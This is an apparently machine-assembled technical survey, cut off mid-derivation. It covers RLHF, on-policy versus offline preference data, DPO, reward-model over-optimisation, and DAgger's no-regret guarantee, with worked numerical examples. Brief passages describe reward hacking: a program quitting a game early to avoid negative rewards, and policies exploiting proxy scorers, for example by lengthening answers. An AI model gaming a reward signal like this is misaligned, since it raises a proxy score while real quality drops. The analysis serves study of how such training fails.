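# On-Policy Preference Collection and No-Regret Learning Guarantees

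## How models are trained on comparisons, and what on-policy means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In on-policy preference collection, the current version of the model being trained generates the responses to be compared. The alternative is to use a fixed set of responses from an earlier version or from other models. No-regret learning is a branch of learning theory about repeated decisions. A learner's regret is its total loss over many rounds minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight, and a no-regret method makes the average regret per round approach zero. Theorists have used such methods to prove that a learner that gathers corrections on its own behaviour avoids a common failure of learning from someone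 else's behaviour.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. It was attractive because nobody had to write a reward function, the formula that scores a learning program's behaviour. Such formulas are hard to get right. In one known failure, a program quits a game early to escape negative rewards.

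### One round of training

In this literature, a language model is a policy, written π, that gives each prompt x a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models in three steps. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model, a network that gives each response a score, to those rankings. Finally, the team used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO to train the policy to earn high scores from the reward model on another 31,000 prompts, which had no human labels.

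Getting from "this one is better" to a numerical score takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response has a score r(x, y), and the chance that a rater prefers one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

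Two responses with equal scores are each preferred with probability one half, and when the gap is wide, the higher-scoring response is almost certain to be preferred. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so we can't learn from comparisons how good a response is in absolute terms. Developers fit the reward model by choosing the r that makes the observed labels most likely. This r minimises the sum of −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)) over all comparisons, where y₊ is the response the rater preferred and y₋ is the other one.

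With r in hand, the policy should earn high scores without straying far from where it began. The starting model is the reference policy, π_ref. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

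The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the positive number β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, so does the best policy, however high the reward. Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible for text, so PPO approaches the solution by sampling responses and adjusting the policy in small steps.

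### A comparison with numbers

Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue and only two responses are possible. Response A is that air scatters blue light more than red, and response B is that the sky reflects the sea. The reference policy gives A 20% of the time and B 80%. The reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers A to B with probability σ(1) = 0.731 when A's score is 1 higher. If the rater picks A, the comparison adds −log 0.731 = 0.313 to the reward model's loss. If the rater picks B, it adds 1.313, and refitting pulls the two scores closer together.

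With β = 0.5, the solution multiplies A's probability by e² ≈ 7.39 and leaves B's unchanged, giving weights of 1.478 and 0.8. After rescaling, the policy answers A 64.9% of the time and B 35.1%. The expected reward is 0.649, the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.474, and the objective is 0.649 − 0.5 × 0.474 ≈ 0.41. Staying at the reference policy would score 0.20, and always answering A would score 0.195, because the KL penalty slightly exceeds the gain in reward. So the optimal policy still gives the false answer more than a third of the time, even though the reward model ranks the two answers correctly. With β = 0.1, the policy would answer A more than 99.9% of the time, which is desirable if the reward model is right but very harmful if it is wrong.

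### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) made the separate reward model unnecessary. The trick is to read the solution backwards. If the best policy for a reward r has the form above, then the reward is β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus β log Z(x). Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and the awkward term Z(x), which is the same for both responses, cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

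$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

In the sky example, training starts with π equal to π_ref. Both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance of preferring A is one half, and the loss on a label for A is 0.693. Once the policy answers A 64.9% of the time, the logarithms are 1.177 and −0.823. Their difference is 2, half of that is 1, and the loss is 0.313, the same as for the reward model. With a single label, the loss would keep falling as the policy's probability of answering A approached 1. If there are many raters and 73.1% of them choose A, the loss is lowest when the policy answers A 64.9% of the time.

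DPO can use any stored pair of responses with a preference label, and its formula is the same whether the policy, an older model or a person wrote them. PPO, by contrast, needs samples from the policy it is training. DPO's flexibility is the main reason the source of the responses became an open question.

### Who writes the responses, and who judges them

The word "on-policy" can refer to two choices, which researchers often conflate. The first is whether the responses come from the current policy or from a dataset that existed before training. The second is who or what judges them. People or another language model can give new judgements on what the policy has just written, or developers can use a fixed scorer, meaning a reward model trained once and not updated while the policy trains. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) similarly sorts preference datasets by the source of the responses and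 the function that assigns the labels. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, also separates the kind of supervision from the origin of the text.

The word "online" is ambiguous in the same way. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the original RLHF recipe online because PPO trains on the policy's own samples. Chen and colleagues use "online RLHF" only for procedures that collect additional preference labels during training. InstructGPT's third step is online only in the first sense.

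| Who writes the responses | Fixed scorer, or labels from before training | Fresh AI labels | Fresh human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Offline DPO | – | – |
| Current policy | Standard RLHF (the PPO step); iterated DPO with a reward model | Iterated DPO with an AI judge; iterated RLHF with simulated raters | Iterated RLHF; iterated DPO with human raters |

Two cells are empty by definition, since a label counts as fresh only if it concerns what the current policy wrote.

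Offline DPO remains common. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the DPO data behind OLMo 3, an open model. For 125,000 of the pairs, the candidate responses came from 23 open models, and GPT-4.1 chose the winner and the loser.

Standard RLHF is harder to classify than the table suggests. When contractors rank the supervised model's responses, that model is the current policy, so the comparisons are on-policy. PPO then changes the policy, but the labels still apply to the old model's responses. Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers can repeat the last two steps, and a minority of their own comparisons came from policies already trained with PPO. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, production systems rarely stop after one pass. However, a system can also sample fully on-policy without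 collecting new human judgements. At this stage of training, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes only the prompts, not the human labels, from a well-known human preference dataset and uses an open reward model to score the policy's responses.

Iterated DPO repeatedly samples pairs of responses from the latest policy, has a person or a model label them, and runs DPO on the labeled pairs. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an extreme version, called online AI feedback, in which the current model writes two responses at every training step and a second language model picks one. Using a judge inside the training loop adds expense and slows training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) mentions a compromise in which developers generate one batch from the current model before a DPO run and mix it with older data.

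Iterated RLHF still uses a reward model, but trains a new one each round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the procedure for round k. The policy from round k − 1 writes two responses to each prompt, and a rater labels them. The developers then train a new reward model on the latest labels alone, a sample from each round, or all the labels so far, and optimise the policy against it. In the paper's experiments, a large reward model provides the labels, which is why the table has a place for simulated raters.

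An AI judge and a fixed scorer differ less than the columns imply. A language model with frozen weights and a frozen prompt is also a fixed function, and a policy can learn to produce responses that it rates highly. The typical reward model, however, is trained on comparisons of responses from one early policy, so it must extrapolate as the policy changes. A general-purpose judge isn't tied to one policy's responses in this way. Whether its verdicts count as the truth or as another approximation depends on whose preferences the developers want the model to satisfy.

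### Over-optimisation

Sampling from the current policy does not keep a fixed scorer accurate. Over-optimisation is a rise in the learned score while quality by the true standard falls, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this "gold" model, then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. They attribute the fall to the policy drifting away from the responses on which the proxy was trained.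 For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy keeps giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping. In their runs, a KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to the win rates of DPO-style methods.

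More labels push the peak outwards, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model rewards as independent draws from a bell curve and prove that the gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the rewards, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the ceiling. Even with p = 1, doubling the ceiling for 1,000 comparisons would take about eight trillion comparisons. The proof assumes that the pairs are chosen without knowledge of the rewards. On-policy collection with fresh labels violates that assumption, because each round's responses come from a policy trained on earlier labels. Aouad and colleagues leave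 this adaptive collection to future work.

Gao and colleagues estimated how much fresh labels might help. Suppose developers split a total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model on new human labels before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k, so four rounds would add about 1.39·b·d. The whole benefit comes from using each reward model over a shorter distance. In this calculation, retraining does not reduce the part of the loss that comes from noise in the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not test the estimate.

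### The question

On-policy responses often give better models. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, DPO on a model's own responses improved it far more than DPO on another model's responses. Imitation learning has a theory that might explain why. Its central method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), runs the learner, has an expert label the situations the learner reaches, adds those labels to the earlier ones, and refits. Iterated RLHF with pooled labels follows almost the same steps.

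The resemblance to DAgger is limited in two ways. DAgger's expert supplies the right action, whereas a rater only picks the better of two responses, both of which may be bad. DAgger also needs new labels from the expert in every round, which groups it with the methods in the two right-hand columns of the table. *Rufus-Air* and the PPO step of standard RLHF belong in the left-hand column, where the scorer never changes. If on-policy sampling helps those methods as much, new feedback cannot fully explain its benefit.

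## The guarantee for iterative data aggregation

In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert. The simplest approach, behaviour cloning, records what the expert does in each situation and trains a policy to predict those actions. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes how this fails in a driving game. A linear model predicted a human driver's steering well, even on held-out recordings, but the car soon ran off the road when the model steered. The recordings came from a competent driver, so nearly all showed the car near the middle of the road. Once a small error moved the car towards the edge, the model received images unlike its training data and made worse errors. Extra recordings of good driving did not help.

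### How errors compound

Suppose a task lasts T steps. At each step the policy observes a state s and takes an action a, which has a cost C(s, a) between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost of running π for T steps. The expert is π*, and d_π is the distribution of states that π visits.

Let a cloned policy disagree with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the task's length:

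$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Syed and Schapire give a short argument for a bound of this kind in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. The policy has T chances to depart from the expert, each with probability ε, so the two would differ at some state in at most a fraction Tε of the expert's runs. In all other runs the policy matches the expert exactly. After a departure, the policy might incur the maximum cost at every step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε.

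Such growth can really occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced DAgger, cite an example from Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts a sequence one item at a time. In training, the learner sees the correct previous item and errs with probability ε. In use, it sees its own previous prediction, and the expected number of errors is

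$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

Errors compound in this way when the items are yes-or-no and one error makes every later prediction wrong until a second error reverses it. Over T = 100 predictions, an error rate of ε = 0.01 suggests one error, but the learner makes about 29. For very small ε, the number of errors is close to T²ε/2. Later theorists have disputed how often errors grow quadratically with T outside such constructions.

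Ross and Bagnell's first remedy was to train a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns from the expert's first actions. The developers then run it for one step, hand control to the expert, and train the second policy on what the expert does next. Each policy trains on the kind of states it will encounter in use, so errors no longer compound. But a task of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, and the developers can't stop before training the last one. DAgger gets a similar guarantee with a single policy.

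### DAgger, line by line

The algorithm starts with an empty dataset D and an arbitrary first policy π̂₁. In each round i from 1 to N, it does the following:

1. Form a mixed policy π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. At every step, the expert chooses the action with probability β_i, and the learner's current policy chooses it otherwise.
2. Run π_i on the task and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states, including the states where the learner acted.
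4. Add the new pairs of states and expert actions to D, keeping all the earlier ones.
5. Train the next policy, π̂_{i+1}, on the whole of D.

At the end, the algorithm returns whichever of the trained policies does best in a validation test.

In the third step, the expert's answer serves only as a label. If the learner steers left and the expert would have steered right, the car still goes left, and the next state results from that choice. The dataset therefore comes to include examples of how to recover from the learner's own mistakes. Keeping the earlier data stops the next policy from forgetting situations that the latest runs missed.

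The mixing parameter β_i is useful because early policies are poor and, on their own, may spend most of a run in states that a better policy would never reach. Ross and colleagues usually set β₁ = 1, so the first round is plain behaviour cloning. After that, β_i can drop straight to zero, which leaves nothing to tune, or shrink by a constant factor each round, as in β_i = 0.5^{i−1}. The theory requires only that the average of the β_i tend to zero.

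### Regret and Follow-the-Leader

The analysis of DAgger borrows from online learning, the field that studies no-regret methods and makes no assumptions about where the data come from. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces the field with a guessing game. In round i, an adversary picks a secret number y_i between 0 and 1, the player guesses x_i, and the player's loss is (x_i − y_i)². The adversary can make any single round go badly, so the sensible measure is regret. With ℓ_i for the loss in round i, it is

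$$\mathrm{Regret}_N = \sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(x_i) - \min_x \sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(x)$$

A no-regret method must succeed whatever the adversary does.

A player using Follow-the-Leader chooses, in each round, whatever would have been best over all the earlier rounds. In the guessing game, that choice is the average of the numbers so far. If the adversary picks 1, 0, 1 and the player opens with 0.5, the guesses are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the total loss is 1.5. The best fixed guess, 2/3, has a loss of 0.67, so the regret is 0.83.

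Orabona proves that the regret of this strategy is at most 4 + 4 ln N for any sequence of numbers. The proof begins with an imaginary player who can include each round's number in the average before guessing. Induction shows that this player does at least as well as the best fixed guess. The real player is one round behind, but the i-th number can move an average of i numbers by at most 1/i, so the delay adds at most 4/i to the loss in round i. Summing these terms over N rounds gives the bound. After 1,000 rounds, the total regret is at most about 31.6, or 0.032 per round.

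The proof does not require the future to resemble the past. The bound holds even if the adversary sees each guess before picking a number, and *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) likewise allows losses that depend on the learner's choices. DAgger needs a guarantee that allows this dependence, because the learner's policy affects which states it visits and therefore which loss it faces.

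Follow-the-Leader's regret depends on the shape of the loss. A function is strongly convex with constant μ if it curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola μx²/2. *The Interplay Between Stability and Regret in Online Learning* (2012) proves that Follow-the-Leader has regret of at most (2L²/μ)(1 + ln N) when every loss is strongly convex with constant μ and has a slope of at most L. For the squared loss in the guessing game, L and μ are both 2, which gives Orabona's bound again.

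Without curvature the strategy can fail completely, as *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021) notes for linear losses. Suppose the player picks a number between −1 and 1, and the loss is that number times a slope. If the slopes are −0.5, 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, the leader alternates between 1 and −1, always matching the sign of the next slope. The player therefore loses 1 in every round after the first, whereas always choosing 0 would have produced no loss. Hazan adds that losses must also be bounded, since otherwise an adversary could make the first round's loss too large for later success to offset.

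### Why some policy in the sequence must do well

To apply this to DAgger, let ℓ(s, π) measure how far π departs from the expert's action in state s. It could be the squared difference between two steering angles. The loss for round i is the average over the states visited in that round:

$$\ell_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

In the formula, π_i is the policy that ran in round i and determines the states, and π is any policy scored on those states. If every round contributes the same number of runs, the average loss of π on the pooled data estimates the average of ℓ₁(π), …, ℓ_i(π). Training on all the data finds the policy with the lowest total loss over the rounds so far, so it is Follow-the-Leader with policies in place of guesses.

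The hindsight loss is the average loss of the best fixed policy in the class Π from which the learner chooses:

$$\varepsilon_N = \min_{\pi\in\Pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi)$$

Now take the simple case in which the learner always acts for itself, so that π_i = π̂_i. Write γ_N for the average regret, Regret_N/N. Then

$$\min_{i}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}\big[\ell(s,\hat\pi_i)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;=\; \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

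The inequality holds because the smallest of N numbers cannot exceed their average. The equality is the definition of regret, rearranged. The left side is a policy's loss in the states its own actions lead to, which behaviour cloning fails to control. For a no-regret learner, γ_N approaches zero as N grows, so some policy in the sequence imitates the expert in the states it visits almost as well as the best fixed policy does on the pooled data.

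When the expert sometimes takes control, the states in the dataset are not quite the learner's own. The chance that the expert acts at least once in T steps is at most Tβ_i, which leads Ross and colleagues to add a penalty of

$$\frac{2\ell_{\max}}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \min(1,\,T\beta_i)$$

where ℓ_max is the largest possible loss. For T = 100, this comes to about 17ℓ_max/N with β_i = 0.5^{i−1} and 107ℓ_max/N with β_i = 0.9^{i−1}. If the expert acts only in the first round, it is 2ℓ_max/N. All three vanish as N grows, but leaning on the expert for longer means more rounds.

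The guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, or to one drawn at random from it, but the last policy may perform poorly. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives a similar guarantee for the last policy when the distribution of visited states stabilizes over the rounds. Bagnell reports that in practice the last policy is often good enough.

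The theorem of Ross and colleagues requires N to grow roughly in proportion to T, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the average regret down to the order of 1/T. With the constants of the guessing game and T = 100, getting it below 0.01 would take about 3,700 rounds. Sampling a finite number of runs, m per round, adds a term of ℓ_max√(2 log(1/δ)/(mN)) to the bound, which then holds with probability 1 − δ. Bringing this term below 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 runs in total if ℓ_max = 1, though Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis could reduce the requirement from order T² to roughly order T. These are worst-case figures, and their experiments used 20 rounds.

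### From imitation to cost

Low imitation loss is useful only if it leads to low cost on the task. Ross and colleagues connect the two with a chain of hybrid policies. The hybrid π_{1:t} runs the learner for the first t steps and the expert for the rest, so π_{1:0} is the expert and π_{1:T} is the learner. The total gap is then a sum of T small ones:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^T \big[J(\pi_{1:t}) - J(\pi_{1:t-1})\big]$$

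The policies in each bracket behave identically except at step t, where one follows the learner and the other follows the expert. The bracket is zero if both choose the same action. Otherwise, it equals the cost of taking the learner's action at step t and then following the expert, minus the cost of following the expert throughout. Let u be the largest value this difference can take. If the learner's loss is at least as large as its probability of disagreeing with the expert, and that loss averages ε on the learner's own states, the brackets add up to at most uTε.

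The proof above supplies a policy whose loss on its own states is at most ε_N plus a small remainder. With a number of rounds on the order of uT, again up to logarithmic factors, the remainder adds only a constant to the total cost:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

With T = 100, u = 1 and an error rate of 0.01, the extra-cost term T²ε for behaviour cloning is 100. A 100-step task cannot cost more than 100, so the bound rules nothing out. For DAgger, the corresponding term uTε_N is 1, and the bound adds the constant. This comparison assumes that ε and ε_N are equal, which may favour DAgger. Cloning has to match the expert only in states the expert visits, whereas ε_N also covers the more unusual states that the learners visited.

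The size of u depends on how quickly the expert can repair a mistake. A driver who finds the car drifting towards the edge of the road steers back within a second or two, so u is small, however badly the learner would have handled it. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1. But a mistake that nobody can undo may incur a cost of 1 at every remaining step. Then u is close to T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

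Later papers use the term "recoverability" for the condition that u is small. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) describes it as necessary and sufficient for avoiding compounding errors with an efficient algorithm. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) applies DAgger's guarantee to a model that revises a program over several turns. In this setting, an expert can always recover in one step by writing a correct program, whatever the earlier failed attempts were.

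The imitation loss can be small even when u is large. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a learner driving along a cliff. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, and the expert is easy to imitate once the car has gone over the edge, because the expert then just holds the wheel straight. A policy that drives off at once could therefore have a low imitation loss. Their alternative, AggreVaTe, has the expert take over after a trial action and records the cost of the rest of the run. It then trains the policy to choose actions with a low expected cost, so going over the cliff counts for far more than a slight swerve.

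### The experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. The first was Super Tux Kart, a racing game. A human expert steered a kart around a track that floats in space. The kart could fall off at any point, and the game then put it back in the centre. The learner was a linear model that chose a steering angle five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images, and the researchers measured performance by counting falls per lap.

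Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, since the expert's laps were all similar. Bagnell reports that it fell three to four times per lap. SMILe, an earlier method from Ross and Bagnell that adds a new policy to a random mixture in every round, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Cloning and DAgger used the same expert, the same kind of model and equal amounts of data, so the comparison isolates the effect of where the labels were collected, although it covers only one track.

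The Super Mario Bros. experiment was a broader test, with randomly generated stages. The expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The learner used four linear classifiers, one for each button, and took a grid of features around Mario as input. Each of the 20 rounds added 5,000 labelled examples. The score was the average distance Mario travelled before dying, finishing or running out of time. A full stage was about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

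DAgger reached 3,030 with β_i = 0.5^{i−1} and 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round. With β_i = 0.9^{i−1} it learned much more slowly and was still improving at the end, which is consistent with the larger penalty in the theory. DAgger also beat SMILe and every setting of SEARN, another iterative method. Cloning stagnated at a much lower score because the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed what to do when pressed against one. The cloned Mario often got permanently stuck in that position. DAgger's learners also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert then labelled those positions with a jump.

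DAgger helped less in a third experiment, on handwriting recognition. The task was to read a word letter by letter, using the prediction for the previous letter to help identify the next. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right, one trained with the correct previous letter got 83.6%, and DAgger got 85.5%. The words averaged about eight letters, and the previous letter was a small part of the input, so errors had little chance to compound.

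### What the guarantee assumes

1. The expert can label any state that the learner reaches, and the label is the right action. The regret bound needs the labels, because without them the learner cannot compute ℓ_i. It does not need them to be right, since regret compares the learner with the best policy on the same labels. If the expert is wrong, DAgger will learn to imitate the errors, and J(π*) will be high. Likewise, the regret bound survives if the labelling rule changes between rounds, but ε_N rises when no single policy fits both the old and the new labels.

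2. The loss is bounded and strongly convex. Follow-the-Leader needs this for its regret bound. The rest of the argument works with any no-regret method, so a different update rule could replace refitting where the loss lacks the necessary curvature. The models in the two games were linear, with a training objective that is strongly convex. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not cover it. Bagnell notes that formal results exist only for settings such as linear predictors and kernel machines, where no-regret algorithms are known, but he finds the approach remarkably effective outside them too.

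3. The hindsight loss ε_N is small. The regret bound holds whatever its value, but the guarantee is of little use if ε_N is large. If the best policy in the class has a loss of 0.3 on the pooled data, the extra cost can reach 0.3uT, and no number of further rounds will remove it. Bagnell describes the result as an either/or: training finds a policy that performs well, or the pooled data become too hard for the class to fit. Realizability, the assumption that the class contains the expert's own rule, would settle the matter by making ε_N zero. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) objects that this is often impossible, for instance because a self-driving car perceives the road differently from a human driver. The Mario learner had the same handicap, since its expert could read the game's internal state. Ross and Bagnell show how harmful such a gap can be with a choice between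 two roads. An expert takes a short road between cliffs, which no policy in the learner's class can drive safely, although some could manage a longer, safer road. Even AggreVaTe would send the learner down the short road, because it judges each action by what would happen if the expert drove the rest of the way.

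## What carries over when expert actions become comparisons

When a rater's comparisons replace the expert's actions, most of DAgger's proof still holds, but that part applies to the reward model and does not guarantee that the policy is good.

To isolate the effect of comparisons, suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward r*, and that the class of reward models contains r*.

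### The reward model as the learner

Iterated RLHF closely resembles DAgger when developers refit the reward model on all the comparisons so far. Chen and colleagues describe this loop with an added exploration bonus, which the argument below leaves out. In round i, the responses come from π_i, the optimal policy for the current reward model r_i under the KL penalty. In the proof, the reward model takes the place of DAgger's learner because the labels train it, and the policy generates the inputs.

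| | DAgger | Preference collection |
|---|---|---|
| Learner refitted each round | Policy π̂_i | Reward model r_i |
| Input | A state | A prompt x and two responses y₁, y₂ |
| Source of inputs | Running π̂_i | Sampling both responses from π_i, the optimal policy for r_i |
| Label | The expert's action | The response the rater prefers |
| Loss | Disagreement with the expert | −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)) |
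| Aggregation | Refitting on all labelled states | Refitting on all comparisons |
| Hindsight loss ε_N | Average loss of the best fixed policy | Average loss of the best fixed reward model |

DAgger's mixing parameter β_i has no counterpart in preference collection, because raters do not write responses. From here on, β is the coefficient of the KL divergence penalty. The car drifting towards the edge of the road has no counterpart either, since a response to one prompt does not affect the next prompt. On-policy collection therefore corrects for changes in the policy's responses, not for mistakes that compound across prompts.

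The mapping also covers DPO when developers keep all the comparisons. A DPO policy implies a reward, so refitting the policy is the same as refitting a reward model. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes such a method, called Online DPO.

Training only on the latest batch is no longer Follow-the-Leader. In the guessing game, a player who always repeats the last number loses 1 in every round against the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, whereas a fixed guess of one half loses only 0.25. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that uses only the latest batch, and its guarantee needs a different argument.

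### What the regret bound limits

The loss for round i is the reward model's average error in predicting labels on pairs from π_i:

$$\ell_i(r) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y_1,y_2\sim\pi_i(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big)\big]$$

The argument for DAgger then applies unchanged. For a no-regret learner with average regret γ_N,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(r_i) = \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

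On average over the rounds, each reward model predicts the labels on its own policy's responses almost as well as the best single reward model predicts all the labels.

Unlike DAgger's loss, the preference loss usually can't reach zero. When two responses differ by 1 in true reward, raters choose the better one 73.1% of the time, and even r* has an average loss of 0.582. When the responses are equally good, its loss is 0.693. A low loss can therefore mean that the pairs were easy to rank, so picking the round with the lowest loss may pick a poor policy. The excess loss, e_i = ℓ_i(r_i) − ℓ_i(r*), is a better measure. Because r* is in the class, the best fixed model has a total loss no higher than that of r*, so the average of the e_i is at most γ_N and tends to zero as the rounds continue.

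On-policy labels are an improvement over a fixed scorer. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes an error they can correct, in which the policy often gives a bad response that never appears in the offline data. Offline DPO has no label with which to lower that response's probability. With on-policy sampling, the response appears in comparisons, raters mark it as the loser, and training makes it less likely. This works only when the other response in the pair is different. If the policy gives the bad response with probability p, a fraction 2p(1 − p) of pairs contain it and a different response. That is 18% of pairs when p = 0.9, but only 0.02% when p = 0.9999.

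### From predicting labels to choosing responses

Accurate predictions on the policy's own responses do not make it a good policy. To see why, take one prompt and write the regularised value of a policy under reward r as

$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Let π* now stand for the policy that maximises this value under the true reward, and let Δ(y) = r*(y) − r_i(y) be the amount by which the reward model underrates a response. Cen and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, split the gap between the two policies into three parts:

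$$V_{r^*}(\pi^*) - V_{r^*}(\pi_i) = \underbrace{V_{r^*}(\pi^*) - V_{r_i}(\pi^*)}_{=\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta]} + \underbrace{V_{r_i}(\pi^*) - V_{r_i}(\pi_i)}_{\le\;0} + \underbrace{V_{r_i}(\pi_i) - V_{r^*}(\pi_i)}_{=\;-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[\Delta]}$$

The outer parts each compare one policy under two rewards, so the KL penalties cancel and only the errors remain. The middle part cannot be positive, because π_i is the best policy for r_i. Hence

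$$V_{r^*}(\pi^*) - V_{r^*}(\pi_i) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[\Delta]$$

The policy loses value if the reward model underrates the responses that π* gives or overrates those that π_i gives. Adding a constant to every score changes the averages for π* and π_i equally, so the bound does not depend on that constant, which comparisons cannot determine.

On-policy labels are informative about Δ only for responses that π_i produces, so the next step is to express the first average in terms of π_i. Weighting each response by π*(y)/π_i(y) turns an average under π_i into one under π*, which gives

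$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[\Delta] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_i}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_i(y)} - 1\right)\big(\Delta(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[\Delta]\big)\right]$$

Subtracting the mean of Δ on the right changes nothing, because the first factor averages to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the square root of the product of the average squares:

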